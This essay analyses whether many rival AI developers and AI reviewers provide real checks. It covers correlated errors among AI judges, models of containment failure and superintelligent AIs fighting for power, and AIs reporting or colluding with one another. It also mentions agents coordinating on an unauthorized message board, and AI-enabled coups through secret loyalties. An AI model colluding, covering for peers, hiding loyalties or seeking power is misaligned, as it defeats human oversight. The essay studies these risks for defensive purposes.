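Suppose three reviewers check an AI system, and each misses 30 percent of its flaws. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a flaw makes the others no more or less likely to miss it, all three will miss 2.7 percent of the flaws on average (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

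Now suppose that 20 percent of flaws are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because they trained at the same place and use the same tools. Each still misses 30 percent overall, so each misses one in eight of the remaining flaws (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). The share that all three miss is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 percent, more than seven times as many as before. Two reviewers would have missed about 21 percent, so the third adds almost nothing, and adding more reviewers like them could not bring the figure below 20 percent.

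Every reviewer in both groups misses 30 percent of the flaws, so individual miss rates can't distinguish the groups. To tell them apart, someone has to compare which flaws each reviewer missed. Several research teams have now made that comparison for AI models, which already do much of the checking of other models' output.

### How alike the errors of AI systems are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models on another 14,042, and 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. In the group of 71, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed among the three wrong options. In the group of 349, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13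 percent for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also made similar errors when they came from different companies and had different designs.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often one model would have caught the other's mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two careful people might choose the same one.

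Another difficulty is that two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity called CAPA that allows for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement depends on the probability each model gives to each answer. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than chance, and 1 is the maximum. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

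In the same study, nine models marked the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the models' actual accuracy. This bias works against the hope that rivals will expose each other's faults, because judges mark most leniently the models whose mistakes they share.

Models from different countries also tended to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Two of the companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and one, Mistral, is French. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli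 chose many items on which human readers had disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

The newest models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but when one was wrong, another was wrong as well in 64 percent of cases, 7.7 times the usual rate. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always fail together. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is about

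*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which comes to 1.4 for these three.

On 300 cases from a dataset about safe and harmful responses, the same three models were wrong 29 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The invented reviewers with the shared blind spot were wrong 30 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.58, so the pessimistic example describes the leading models of 2026 quite well, at least on this task. Part of the correlation arises because some cases are hard for all strong models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for that, the average correlation among six leading models on the safety cases fell from 0.42 to 0.19. The adjustment helps explain why the models fail together, but they still all miss the flaws that are hard for all of them.

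Coming from different companies did little to make models' errors more independent. On the first 400 cases, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's own models. A gap in ability made much more difference, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. However, a country with lagging AI might still be a poor critic, because independent errors are of little use without accuracy. The small models chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

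Changing the type of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Developers' safety methods may also share faults. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concludes that many of the alignment techniques it examines would fail under the same conditions, though with notable differences.

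There is, however, some evidence that a second model helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which were written by an AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, and contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. The records of the same-model reviews are also unverified transcriptions.

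A 30 percent miss rate may be optimistic. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 research manuscripts and had two older models review them (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, 2026). The models found 12.1 percent of the errors, or 22.2 percent when they were also told to verify the work. At the higher rate, three reviewers who missed errors fully independently would together still overlook 47 percent of them.

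All of these experiments used either questions with known answers or deliberately planted errors. An alignment error in a rival's system may be harder to find, since the system might behave well during tests. Human investigators, company records and reports from victims can also reveal things that no model would notice by reading another model's answers. The experiments therefore give a poor estimate of how many alignment errors rivals would catch, but they are better evidence against assuming that three developers provide three independent opinions.

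### More developers, more chances to fail

Every developer could also cause a disaster. Suppose each independently has a 10 percent chance of a dangerous failure, such as releasing an AI that seeks power for itself. The chance of at least one failure rises from 10 percent with one developer to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, with three.

The other developers can make up for this if they contain the failure. They might disconnect the computers it has taken over, repair the weaknesses it exploits, or make its developer shut it down. If *c* is the chance that they succeed, three developers are safer than one when

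0.271 × (1 − *c*) < 0.10,

which requires *c* to be more than about 63 percent. The threshold rises with the number of developers.

| Developers | Chance that at least one fails | Containment needed to be safer than one developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 47% |
| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 65% | 85% |

The choice of 10 percent matters little. If each developer had only a 1 percent chance of failure, three of them would still need to contain about 66 percent of failures.

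Other simplifications matter more. The calculation assumes that nobody contains a lone developer's failure. If the developer's own staff could contain it 30 percent of the time, the threshold for three developers would rise to 74 percent. The calculation also assumes that containment deals with every failure at once. If the developers had to contain each failure separately, they would need to succeed about 65 percent of the time. It further assumes that all the developers are equally careful, that competition doesn't make any of them less careful, and that containment itself does no harm. The last assumption would be false if one nuclear power bombed another's data centers to stop a runaway AI.

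The calculation also treats failures as independent, although the evidence on shared errors suggests they would not be. Suppose that half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw with a 5 percent chance of making all their systems fail. The chance of any failure falls from 27 to 19 percent because some failures now coincide. But when the shared flaw causes a failure, no sound system is left to contain the others. These two effects nearly cancel, so the threshold rises only from 63 to 65 percent. However, perfect containment, which would remove the whole risk if failures were independent, can't reduce it below 5 percent when the flaw is shared.

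Finding and fixing a flaw before release would work as well as containing it afterwards. For three developers to be safer than one, outsiders would have to do this for about 65 percent of the dangerous flaws that each developer's own tests missed. The mixed pair of reviewers in Song's experiment found 57 percent of the planted errors, but they had the complete text, and rival states would rarely have such good access.

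### The Polarity Problem

So far, states and companies have controlled the AI. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a later stage, when AIs pursue power for themselves and become superintelligent. They call the outcome unipolar if one such AI shapes the future and multipolar if several do, so the terms refer to AIs, not states.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that humanity's ruler will be friendly. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and humanity will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the world with many AIs. Even if most of the AIs were unfriendly, people might have some influence as members of a coalition,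 as small states do in international politics.

The example favors plurality partly because it assumes alignment is so unlikely. If a single ruler had a 90 percent chance of being friendly, a world with many AIs might be more dangerous, because a tenth of them would be hostile and one might be enough to start a lethal pandemic. The example also assumes that each AI's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. If every developer used a training method with the same hidden fault, either nearly all the AIs would be friendly or nearly none would. Humanity would then have about the same 10 percent chance as under a single ruler.

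The rest of the paper asks whether several AIs would survive at all. In the basic model, the first AI to become powerful prepares an attack on the second, which prepares a defense. The attacker wins if

attack time < lag time + defense time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes ten, the second AI survives only if it is less than 20 days behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag is probably months while attack and defense take days. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92 percent.

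They also argue provisionally that attack will be quicker than defense. When an attacker and a defender each find one weakness in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will get through. The defender is safe only after finding nearly all the weaknesses, which takes a much larger investment. If this is right, a contest among several developers a few months apart would end with one winner rather than a lasting balance, and the other AIs would be gone before they could correct the winner's errors.

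In more complicated versions of the model, the AIs weigh the downsides of attacking. They have less reason to attack when they have many rivals with different weaknesses, or when they can't be sure they are ahead. Scarce resources can also help the defender. In one example, an attack takes 100 units of time, while the lag takes 51 and the defense 50, so the attacker wins by one unit. If a shortage makes both attack and defense take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 units and the lag and defense together take 126, so the defender survives.

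Some of these remedies would make it harder to catch errors. AIs that know little about one another's abilities are less likely to attack, but the same secrecy hides their faults. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that adding developers may not make humanity safer overall, because it makes people less likely to agree never to build power-seeking AI and leaves them with more such systems to detect and disable.

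### Paying AIs to inform on each other

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, is more confident that rivalry among AIs could protect people. In his essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that people should get AIs to compete and to report each other's misconduct, because soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a piece for the magazine *Reason*, he compares this to the way people already use lawyers, whom he calls "hypersmart organic predators", against one another.

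The scheme requires AIs that are separate individuals, so that people can hold each one responsible for what it does. Brin (2023) writes in a blog post that rivalry is impossible if a corporation or "politburo" controls the leading AIs, or if the AIs have no distinct identities. He suggests rewarding AIs that expose their rivals' faults with, for example, memory and processor space. He agrees that competition needs rules and referees, as in markets, science, courts, democracy and sports. Brin (2026) suggests that powerful AIs might want such a system themselves, because they would see no sign of other civilizations in the universe and infer that monopolies of power usually end in stagnation. The lack of such signs is weak evidence for that conclusion, and an AI might equally decide that it would run its own monopoly better.

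Brin's argument is about the number of separate AIs, which can differ from the number of powers. A dominant state could run a dozen AIs and reward them for exposing one another, but it would also employ whoever judged their accusations and could ignore any that embarrassed it. If three rival states had all copied one company's model, their AIs would share the same blind spots.

The comparison with lawyers is also weak because lawyers keep each other in check through a judge who understands the case and can rule against either side. If people can't follow what the AIs are doing, an AI rewarded for exposing faults could invent them. Brin's scheme should therefore work best for faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, people can test an AI's claim that a line of code leaks passwords, but not its warning that a rival will betray humanity in ten years.

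### Collusion, and people caught in the middle

AIs might do better by covering for each other than by reporting each other. Even without a secret agreement, each could overlook the other's small violations, expect the same in return, and gradually tolerate larger ones. Two copies of a model working for opposite sides might make the same choice without communicating. OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board during the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but they all worked for one developer, so this is weak evidence about AIs that belong to hostile states.

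Having more AIs helps guard against collusion if each decides independently whether to report it. Suppose ten AIs know about a plot and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 89 percent. If the ten are near copies that all make the same decision, the chance falls to 20 percent. A group of similar AIs is therefore less likely to expose a plot, as well as less likely to notice mistakes.

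Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs will fight rather than bargain. Drawing on work by James Fearon, they argue that each AI has reasons to misrepresent its strength, and that a leading AI could not be trusted to keep a promise once its rival had made concessions. The same distrust would make a conspiracy against humanity harder to sustain. But AIs might be able to prove their intentions in ways that governments can't, for example by letting rivals inspect their code. That would make war among them less likely and conspiracy more likely. People who rely on a balance among AIs need AIs that can make peace but can't conspire, and much the same abilities are useful for both.

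If the AIs can't make peace, humanity may become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty" of their conflict. They accept that frequent conflict could make it safer to gamble once on a single ruler. The level of conflict at which that happens depends on how likely the ruler is to be friendly. If that chance is 10 percent, the gamble has a 90 percent risk of disaster, and conflict among several AIs would carry the same risk over a century if the risk each year were about 2.3 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, having several AIs would be safer over a century only if the risk from their conflict were less than about 0.1 percent a year.

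People could also lose out while the AIs remain at peace. Small states have influence in coalitions because they can offer soldiers, votes or territory, but people may have little to offer once machines can do their work. Even states with something to offer have been sacrificed to keep a balance among stronger ones. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves until no Polish state remained.

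### When plurality is a real check

Reviewers need to make different errors to catch one another's, and knowing their nationalities or employers isn't enough to tell whether they do. Governments could measure how much reviewers' errors differ by planting faults in test systems, asking each reviewer to find them, and comparing which faults each one missed. They could then choose the combination of reviewers that catches the most faults.

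*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which is about AI review of computer code, argues that reviewers need an outside reference for what is correct, even if they differ from one another. Without one, they can check whether code is consistent but not whether it does what people wanted. For AI powers, this reference might be an agreed list of things that no system may do, together with training records and reports of real accidents.

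The reviewers must also see a system before its release and be able to make the developer fix it. Rival governments will resist this because an inspector who can find a fault in a model may learn how to copy the model. An agreement could limit inspectors to certain tests on the developer's own premises, but they would then miss some faults.

The other powers need to build defenses before a dangerous system gets loose, and they can't be so far behind that the system could disable them first. They also need a way to stop it without starting a war. If AIs do the monitoring, people should keep control of the electricity and chips those AIs run on and be able to read what the AIs send each other.

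A few builders with many reviewers would probably be safer than many builders. In the example with the shared blind spot, a third reviewer reduces the share of missed flaws by only about one percentage point, while a third developer raises the chance of a dangerous failure from 19 to 27 percent. A country could review other countries' systems without building its own, by paying for skilled evaluators and enough computing power to run the tests. But it would depend on the builders for access, which it could insist on only if it had some other form of power over them.

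## Judging how an unchallenged power finds and corrects its mistakes

Even a government that lets outsiders look for its errors has to do most of the correcting itself. Somebody must notice that a policy or a machine is doing harm and report it to people who can act. Those people must then admit the mistake and reverse it. If any of these steps fails, the mistake remains.

Small weaknesses at each step add up. Suppose that in any year each step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the one before it has succeeded. The chance of correcting a mistake that year is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. If each step works only 40 percent of the time, the yearly chance of correction drops to 2.6 percent. Suppose also that a mistake has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each year that it lasts. If *c* is the yearly chance of catastrophe and *k* is the yearly chance of correction, the chance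 that the catastrophe comes first is

*c* / (*c* + *k* − *ck*).

This is about 4 percent when the steps work 70 percent of the time, and about 28 percent when they work 40 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, and in practice the steps influence one another, because people soon stop reporting mistakes to a leader who never admits them.

### How power weakens each step

People notice a failure more easily when they have something to compare it with. After 1949, Germans could compare two economic systems within one divided country, and about three million of them left the East for the West before the East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Their departure was evidence against the East German system that no official could falsify. Under a single world power, people would have no other system to compare with their own and nowhere else to move.

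People are less likely to report problems when they are afraid. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma". The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to show discontent, so a powerful ruler knows little about what his subjects really think. In Wintrobe's account, dictators therefore buy loyalty as well as threatening people, but the rewards give people a reason to fake it. Wintrobe was writing about a ruler's ignorance of his own support, but fear can hide a failed harvest or a faulty machine in the same way.

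Subordinates may also tell a boss what he wants to hear even when they aren't terrified of him. In a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast, workers slant their reports toward what they think their supervisor already believes, because he judges their work. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) points out that a rational supervisor in this model allows for the slant, so he learns less than he could but his decisions are not systematically biased. A supervisor who wants to believe the reports will not allow for the slant enough. The paper suggests that something similar happened at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive fired two dissenting risk managers before it went bankrupt in 2008. Lehman had plenty of competitors, so rivalry alone doesn't keep reports honest.

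Admitting and reversing a mistake is hardest for the person who made it. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political philosophers should spend less time asking who should rule and ask instead how institutions can stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. He thought democracy was distinctive because people can remove their government without bloodshed. A new government usually has less reason to defend the old one's mistakes. Where nobody can remove the leader, a mistake may last until he changes his mind or dies. Even if the dominant power were a democracy, people abroad would have no way to remove its leaders.

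### False harvests and the Lushan meeting

The Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong launched in China in 1958, failed at every step. Mao wanted to industrialize the country within a few years and merge its farms into huge communes. The Soviet Union had recently promised to overtake the United States, and Mao had responded by promising that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. He pressured Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, into openly confessing that they had been wrong to argue for a slower pace, and he promoted officials who shared his enthusiasm.

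Local officials then competed to report enormous harvests. In September 1958, Guangdong province claimed a rice yield equivalent to about 450 tonnes per hectare, more than forty times a good modern harvest. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that reported their output to Beijing that year, all of which exaggerated it. Jilin exaggerated least, adding 13 percent, while Sichuan doubled its figure and Shandong quadrupled its own.

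Leaders in Beijing knew the harvest figures were too high, but not by how much. In November 1958 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin made what he thought was a generous allowance for exaggeration. He estimated the harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. At one point the leaders worried about what to do with the surplus grain. At Mao's suggestion, China sowed about 10 percent less land with grain in 1959, and its grain exports that year were the highest of the 1950s and 1960s.

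The leaders had few other ways to learn the truth. They had closed the private grain markets, so they could not detect a shortage from rising prices. Newspapers printed the claims of miracles, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. According to Fan and colleagues, even the head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders and privately keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

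In July and August 1959 the party leadership met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Teiwes and Sun write that Mao at first seemed prepared to change the policy significantly. On July 14 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a letter that criticized the Leap and the false reports but did not mention famine.

Mao (1959) answered on July 23 in *Speech At The Lushan Conference*. He took the main responsibility for the mistakes of 1958 and 1959, including a steel campaign that had sent ninety million people into what he called a great catastrophe. He urged his listeners to correct him and rejected the idea that nobody could contradict the chairman. But he warned that some of his critics were only "thirty kilometres away from the rightists", and said that if a newspaper printed nothing but bad news, the state would perish within a week.

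Peng lost his post. The economist Thayer Watkins notes that Peng's criticism coincided with Soviet criticism of the Leap, and that Mao suspected collusion. The party then accused 3.65 million officials in a campaign against "rightists". It conceded in 1961 that 70 percent of these accusations were wrong, according to Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a review of a collection of party documents. In six of the documents, investigators found that local authorities had intercepted letters to Mao and other leaders. The authorities sent one of the writers, a propaganda official who had written to Mao about mass starvation, to hard labor.

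The 1959 harvest was about 15 percent smaller than the one before. Even so, the state took 39.7 percent of the grain crop, or 28 percent after selling some back to the countryside. Bernstein gives both shares as records. Officials who had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors now had to deliver the grain they had reported, and some tortured villagers to find supplies that did not exist.

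### Relief without much admission

The turning point came in October 1960, when Mao read a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people. Mao was shocked, though he blamed lower-level officials and class enemies. He sent colleagues to investigate the countryside and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home region of Hunan and saw for himself how severe the famine was.

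The Chinese government then reduced its demands for grain, imported 5.8 million tons and sent millions of workers back to the farms. Fan and colleagues estimate that more than 10 million people died in 1960 and about 2 million in 1961. Deaths fell even though rural people kept less grain per person in 1961 than in any of the previous three years. Relief caused the drop, and much of it could have come earlier, because state granaries still held 16.5 million tons in 1960.

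The party was slower to admit what had gone wrong. At a conference of 7,000 officials in 1962, Beijing's party leader, Peng Zhen, said that a lack of self-criticism for even a thousandth of Mao's mistakes would have a terrible influence on the party, according to China Books Review (2026). Mao lost some influence, then launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, partly to remove Liu. The official explanation for the famine was bad weather and corrupt local officials. As late as 2014, articles in party journals questioned whether a mass famine had happened, according to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014).

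### What the leaders knew, and how many people died

Historians disagree about which step failed worst. Fan and colleagues blame reporting. They compared the grain flows that Beijing controlled with those that the provinces controlled. Provincial officials were already returning more grain to the worst-hit areas in 1959, which suggests that they knew about the famine. Beijing's delay until 1961 in reducing the amount it took from the worst-hit provinces suggests that it did not know.

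The second inference is shakier, because a government can know about a famine and still not act. In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein argues that Mao learned in late 1958 that the Leap was starving peasants, and recognized that pressure on officials was a major cause. Bernstein also notes that in the spring of 1959 Mao worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. On this account, Mao had enough information and wilfully ignored it when he revived the policy and the pressure after Lushan.

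Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, blame much of the famine on a procurement system that could not adjust. Their estimates suggest the countryside overall kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death, so some areas must have lost far more than others. The state set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, and the most productive regions suffered the largest shortfalls. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of the deaths to this rigidity. Fan and colleagues reply that the central government did reduce quotas after floods in 1954 and 1956, when it knew about the damage.

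All three explanations could be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. Beijing could have used satellites and AI to measure how much rice was growing in Guangdong, but this would not have helped much if Mao was determined to ignore the results.

Estimates of famine deaths range from about 16 million to 45 million. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, reports that specialist demographers had proposed figures between 18 and 32.5 million, and criticizes the historian Frank Dikötter for reaching a minimum of 45 million. The estimates depend heavily on how many people would have died anyway. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate by about 650,000 deaths a year. Ó Gráda considers Dikötter's normal rate, 10 per thousand, implausibly low for such a poor country.

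### Sen on famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Rulers seldom go hungry in a famine, so they need some other reason to prevent one. Elections give them that reason, and newspapers report where people are hungry. India suffered a terrible famine in Bengal in 1943 under British rule but has had none on that scale since independence in 1947. Sen thinks the lack of opposition parties and critical newspapers helps explain why China kept to its disastrous policies for three years during the Great Leap Forward famine.

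India's record doesn't prove that democracy made the difference. China was even poorer than India, with an income per head of $568 in 1957 against India's $876, in the data Ó Gráda uses. There are also possible counterexamples, such as Malawi, which had an elected government and a fairly open press during its 2002 food crisis. Many researchers call that crisis a famine, though it was far smaller than China's.

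The main criticism of Sen's claim is that it covers only hunger that is sudden and easy to see. Sen himself, writing with Jean Drèze, calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, it caused as many extra deaths every eight years or so as the Great Leap famine had killed in China. Voters and reporters respond much more readily to crowds of starving people than to children who are slightly underfed for years. Similarly, the press would soon report an AI system's attack on a hospital, but it might never notice an AI system slowly making a society worse at governing itself.

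### Learning from rivals, and fighting them

Foreign competition may correct mistakes that domestic politics does not. In *The European Miracle* (1981), the historian Eric Jones argued that Europe's division into many states protected it from stagnation, because no ruler could stop a new idea everywhere. States copied their neighbors' successes and took in their refugees. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, about 200,000 French Protestants took their skills and savings to countries such as England, the Dutch Republic and Prussia. When the Chinese court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, China had no second court to continue them.

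Walter Scheidel took the argument further in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He thinks Europe grew rich largely because nobody managed to rebuild an empire on the scale of Rome's. Rulers who had to compete for money, soldiers and talent bargained with merchants and tolerated inventors, while the ruler of a large empire had less need of either.

But these states also fought one another almost constantly. The two world wars alone killed at least 75 million people, more than the highest estimate for the Great Leap famine. Some of the learning that Jones and Scheidel describe came from war, because defeat exposed weak armies and bad finances. Nuclear weapons have made war a hopeless way to correct mistakes.

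Competition also penalizes only mistakes that weaken a state. European powers took part in the Atlantic slave trade for more than three centuries, and competition did little to stop them because the trade made some of them richer. An AI developer that neglects safety might likewise look successful until its system fails, and its rivals might copy it.

Some benefits of competition between countries don't require war or an arms race. Countries can compare schools, taxes and safety rules, and people can move to places that do better. Negotiated joint control of the most dangerous AI could preserve most of this variety in policy. A dominant power could allow it too, but could later change its mind.

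### Rivals abroad and checks at home

Whether a government has rivals abroad is a separate question from whether anyone at home can restrain it. The examples so far mix the two, as the table shows.

| | Checks at home | No effective checks at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals abroad** | India since 1947 | China in 1959 |
| **No rival able to resist** | A dominant democracy | A dominant autocracy |

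In 1959 China faced a hostile United States across the Taiwan Strait and an increasingly unfriendly Soviet Union to the north, but having these rivals did not prevent the famine. Rivalry helped inspire the Great Leap Forward and may have helped discredit Peng Dehuai. The famine therefore provides good evidence of what happens without domestic checks, but little evidence of what happens without foreign rivals.

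Foreign examples did help China later. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, two years after Mao's death, and their prosperity supported his case for economic reform. Reform came nearly twenty years after the famine began and might have taken longer if Mao had lived. But under a single world power, there would have been no Japan or Singapore following a different path.

Nothing in history quite matches the lower row of the table. The nearest case to a dominant democracy is the United States after 1991, when it was the only great power. It invaded Iraq in 2003, claiming that the country held banned weapons. American inspectors reported the next year that they had found no stockpiles, and newspapers covered the failure in detail. Voters re-elected President Bush a few weeks later, then gave his opponents control of Congress in 2006. Iraqis, who suffered most from the invasion,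 had no vote in either election. The United States ended its combat mission in 2010 and withdrew its remaining troops at the end of 2011. It had noticed and reported its mistake fairly quickly but took years to reverse course.

### Would a dominant democracy keep its checks?

The Roman historian Sallust thought that fear of Carthage had held the Roman Republic together, and that ambition and greed tore it apart after Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BCE. One man ruled Rome by 27 BCE. Modern historians give more weight to other causes of the republic's fall, such as armies loyal to their generals. Britain is a more encouraging precedent, because it gave many more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, while it was the strongest naval power in the world. But it did not extend the vote to most of its colonial subjects, and it still faced other great powers in Europe.

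Both states needed their people to fight and work. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson, the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. On this view, foreign rivalry gave states a reason to respect their own people. A dominant power would lose that reason, and AI could also remove the need for its citizens' labor.

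Davidson works at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover better than anyone else could. All three methods avoid the need for cooperation from many people who could refuse, which coups have always required.

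Democracy could also decay without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar imagined an America that still holds elections, but where parties choose candidates using biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering better state handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar worries that courts, legislatures and newspapers evolved to work at human speed and may not keep up.

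Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives an economic reason to expect this. Throughout history, the rich and powerful have depended on other people's labor and skill. If AI and robots broke this dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal income for people without work. Carvalho also expects governments to draw the leading AI companies into the security state, which would combine economic and military power. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences.

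There are strong reasons to doubt that it would go so far. Hadshar accepts that almost nobody wants such a future and that many of today's elites would lose from it. Voters and judges could also act while they still had leverage, for example by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders. She suggests giving legislators, courts and investigative journalists access to AI as good as the president's. But some remedies reduce one danger while increasing another. Checking models for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but it would also stop a company from secretly building in a way to disable its systems if a president abused them.

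Most of this could happen in a country that dominates nobody, so dominance isn't to blame for all of it. But dominance lowers the chance of recovery. Hadshar points out that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, whereas a sole hegemon would have no rivals to do either. If one of several powers became a tyranny, its citizens might still flee abroad, and they would see from free countries what they were missing. Having several powers doesn't guarantee recovery, however. Hadshar also imagines a group of tyrannies dividing the world's resources among themselves forever, with AI systems enforcing the deal.

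### Foreign enemies as a reason for silence

Defenders of dominance can answer that the secrecy that comes with rivalry also weakens checks at home. Governments with enemies hide their failures and treat critics as disloyal. Peng's fate fits this pattern if Watkins is right about Mao's suspicions. If a power had no rivals to fear, its press, scientists and courts might be better able to correct its mistakes.

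American plutonium research in the early Cold War gives this argument some support. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic program injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, almost none of whom knew what it was. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify any document on human experiments that might alarm the public or lead to lawsuits. Most of the story came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in November 1993. The next month Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began to open the files and disclosed 204 secret nuclear tests. President Clinton apologized for the experiments in 1995.

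The end of the rivalry made this admission easier, since protecting nuclear secrets from Moscow no longer seemed so urgent. But the 1947 order was meant to prevent embarrassment and lawsuits, which a government has reason to avoid even without foreign enemies. O'Leary also acted in a country with a free press and a new president from the other party. A secure power without such checks would have had little reason to open the files.

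Secrecy may also outlast the rival that justified it. In October 2001, a decade after the Soviet collapse, President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants, on the grounds of fighting terrorism. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. A power that had just subdued the rest of the world would probably still see threats that it thought justified secrecy.

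The end of a rivalry could make mistakes more or less likely to be corrected overall. Suppose it raises the chance that officials report a mistake from 50 to 70 percent, because they can speak more freely, but lowers the chance that leaders reverse a reported mistake from 70 to 50 percent, because no competitor forces them to. The chance of correction would stay at 35 percent. The defender's argument is strongest for a democracy whose checks are already secure, and much weaker for a government that used the struggle for dominance as a reason to weaken its own checks.

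### Enforcement by machines

Disobedience saved lives during the Great Leap. Provincial officials quietly returned grain to hungry villages while Beijing demanded more. Peasants illegally ate unripe crops, and by 1960 the authorities sometimes ignored both this and the black market in food. Bernstein infers from the millions of accusations against officials that many officials must have refused to take part in the violence. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners collapsed after officers of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament.

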